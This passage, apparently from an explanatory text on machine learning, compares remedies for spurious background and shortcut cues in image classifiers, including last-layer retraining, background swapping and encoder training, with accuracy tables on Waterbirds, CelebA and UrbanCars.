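| Worst-group loss, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The 6.7% figure is consistent with the two-feature model, which also misclassifies the conflicting pictures early in training. Stopping early therefore hurts with the ordinary loss but helps with the worst-group loss. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under standard settings was 41.1% with either loss. When training stopped early, it was 25.0% with the ordinary loss and 88.3% with the worst-group loss.

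To use this method, someone must know what the spurious cue is and label it in every training picture. The training set must also contain some pictures in which the cue does not match the class.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies a waterbird on land may not have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished between these possibilities by testing the same networks on birds against a plain grey background.

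| Training pictures | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without conflicting pictures recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the one trained only on conflicting pictures. Its errors on other backgrounds therefore came from the weight it gave to the background. A picture's logits were also close to the sum of the logits for the bird and the background separately, much like the separate terms in the log-odds formula.

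Their remedy keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer. They trained the new layer on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group, and added a penalty that discourages the use of irrelevant features. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for the best version of worst-group training. On CelebA it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a model stops relying on a cue that is usually right.

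The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned some of the features there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results with networks trained from scratch on pictures made of two halves, like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the pictures, a new last layer could use the other half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. The exception was the hardest combination, digits with vehicles, when the digit matched the label in every picture. The network then learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to match that performance.

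Training a new last layer only partly reduces a network's preference for texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this for an ordinary ResNet-50, using the stylised ImageNet pictures, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81% reached by training the whole network on them. The preference therefore seems to lie partly in the features themselves.

Last-layer retraining needs far fewer group labels than worst-group training, but the small set must still contain pictures in which the bird and the background suggest different labels. Without them, nothing in the data would lead the new last layer to give the bird more weight than the background.

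### Remedies that need no conflicting pictures

Some combinations of object and background are rare or impossible to photograph. Two methods from 2026 create them artificially. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train a classifier on recombined pictures, turning the swapped backgrounds that other researchers used as a test into training data. The method has three steps:

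1. A small network learns to separate objects from backgrounds. For Waterbirds, it needed 287 pictures in which a person had marked the patches that contained the bird.
2. An image generator fills the hole that the object leaves in each background.
3. During training, the program pastes each object onto randomly chosen backgrounds, after slightly moving, resizing or rotating it.

When Roder and Schweighofer removed all conflicting pictures from the Waterbirds training set, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%. Ordinary training scored 33.4%, worst-group training 27.6% and last-layer retraining 15.1%. An older method that also recombines pictures, but uses exact outlines of the birds, scored 79.1%.

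Filling the hole with the picture's average colour instead of a realistic filling lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. It matters much more that the marked patches cover the whole object. When people marked only patches that lay entirely on the bird, worst-group accuracy fell sharply, presumably because parts of the bird stayed in the background and still predicted the label.

Without conflicting pictures, adding strong augmentation (Mixup, CutMix and colour changes) to ordinary training reduced worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. Mixup and CutMix had raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, so a technique that helps with one collection of difficult pictures can strengthen a shortcut in another.

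The second method changes the encoder of a vision-language model before anyone trains a classifier on it. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, start from the observation that the encoding of a picture is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. They paste one object onto K random backgrounds and average the encodings:

average ≈ v_object + (1/K) Σ_k v_background,k

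As K grows, the background term approaches the same constant for every class, so it no longer helps to tell classes apart. Zaazou and Thomas then train the encoder to give the object nearly this average encoding on any background. The network learns to suppress the background rather than subtract a fixed background direction from its encodings.

The cosine similarity between the encoding of a combined picture and the sum of the encodings of its two parts measures how well the sum describes the encoding. It was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2 in models of similar size. These values probably overstate how separable the two parts are. The encodings of natural images all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated pictures can have a high similarity.

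The method's results don't depend on that measurement. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training a new last layer on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the bird:

| Encoder | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained on the same recombined pictures with ordinary class labels | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Trained towards the average encodings | 91.8% | 92.7% |

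The second row shows that much of the gain comes from training on objects against random backgrounds, and the third row shows that the average encodings add considerably more. The recombined pictures used the same collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds, which makes this test relatively easy. On ordinary photographs from CounterAnimal, the gain in worst-group accuracy over the original encoders was smaller but still above 10 points. In a test with cars and trucks, CLIP gained 30 points even though the extra training included no trucks. Without a new last layer, SigLIP 2 improved only from 50.9% to 59.1% on Waterbirds.

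Fifty cut-out objects were enough to get within 3 points of the full result if each appeared on at least 16 backgrounds. The method makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds, so it is a poor choice for a model that also has to describe scenes.

Each of these remedies requires different knowledge in advance:

| Remedy | What someone must provide | Needs conflicting pictures? |
|---|---|---|
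| Balancing the groups by removing pictures | The group of every training picture | Yes |
| Training for the worst group | The group of every training picture | Yes |
| Retraining the last layer | A small set balanced across groups | Yes |
| Background swapping | Rough object masks for a few hundred pictures | No |
| Training towards average encodings | Cut-out objects of a similar kind and varied backgrounds | No |

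The last two still depend on the spurious cue being in the background, so they can't correct for a cue that is part of the object, such as a person's apparent gender when the task is to recognise hair colour. By contrast, blurring before subsampling requires no knowledge of the pictures, but it addresses a different error.

### Several shortcuts at once

Photographs usually contain more than one spurious cue, and someone trying to correct for them may know about only one. Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others.

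The two-feature model suggests how this can happen. We can add a companion object as a third feature, also of size 1 and right 95% of the time, independently of the background. After ten steps of training, the background and the companion each have a weight of 1.4. Without the background cue in the training pictures, the companion's weight after ten steps is 1.9. The background cue had lowered the loss on many pictures, leaving less error for the companion's weight to correct. A test that varied only the background would show an improvement and miss the increased reliance on the companion.

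Suppressing one cue doesn't always strengthen the rest. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. These traces can predict a label because people photograph or process some subjects in similar ways. For example, photographers tend to use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land.

The researchers compressed ImageNet's training images in 22 ways and varied how strongly the type of compression predicted the class. When it predicted the class more strongly, a ResNet-50 trained on the images became more sensitive to compression and less accurate on the original validation images. Its features also carried more information about resizing and the make of the camera, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

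Stojnić and colleagues added a layer to existing models and trained it to make the type of compression harder to detect from their features. This also made the models less sensitive to other traces. Random colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale during training had a similar effect.

The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the cues share features. Compression and resizing both alter fine pixel patterns, so a network that ignores those patterns becomes less sensitive to both. A city street and a traffic light look different, so a network can stop using one while still using the other.

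### Larger vision-language models

A larger model trained on more varied pictures might learn to ignore misleading cues without anyone naming them. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and no extra training for the tasks. One test was UrbanCars, which Zhiheng Li and colleagues built from images of city and country cars with two spurious cues, a city or country background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car, background and object give eight groups.

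The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if the order of the models is the same on both measures and near 0 if the two are unrelated:

| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models usually did better on ImageNet, but size hardly predicted how well they handled the two cues in UrbanCars. When models differed only in size, the larger one did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. The individual changes were large and went both ways, so this is good evidence that size alone is not a reliable remedy, but weak evidence that it does harm.

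Results for separate groups are better evidence that a model relies on the cues than a low worst-group score, which a general tendency to answer "country car" would also produce. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when both cues agreed with the car, but only at 0.16 when both disagreed. For the number of training pictures, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models thus improved mainly where the surroundings helped, while more training data was associated with better results in both cases.

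Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of training pictures. Models trained on one selected set of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole gap to selection, but the models also differed in design. Models trained on another selected set of 2.5 billion pictures averaged only 49.7%, so the method of selection seems to matter.

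The study doesn't include the much larger models that answer in free text. Roder and Schweighofer tested one such model, Qwen3-VL, on Waterbirds and prompted it to ignore the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%, far above the 31.5% of the CLIP model they tested, but it did much worse without the instruction. Prompting can therefore reduce such a model's reliance on a known cue. In this test, it was less effective than retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50, which gave 90.7% when conflicting pictures were available.
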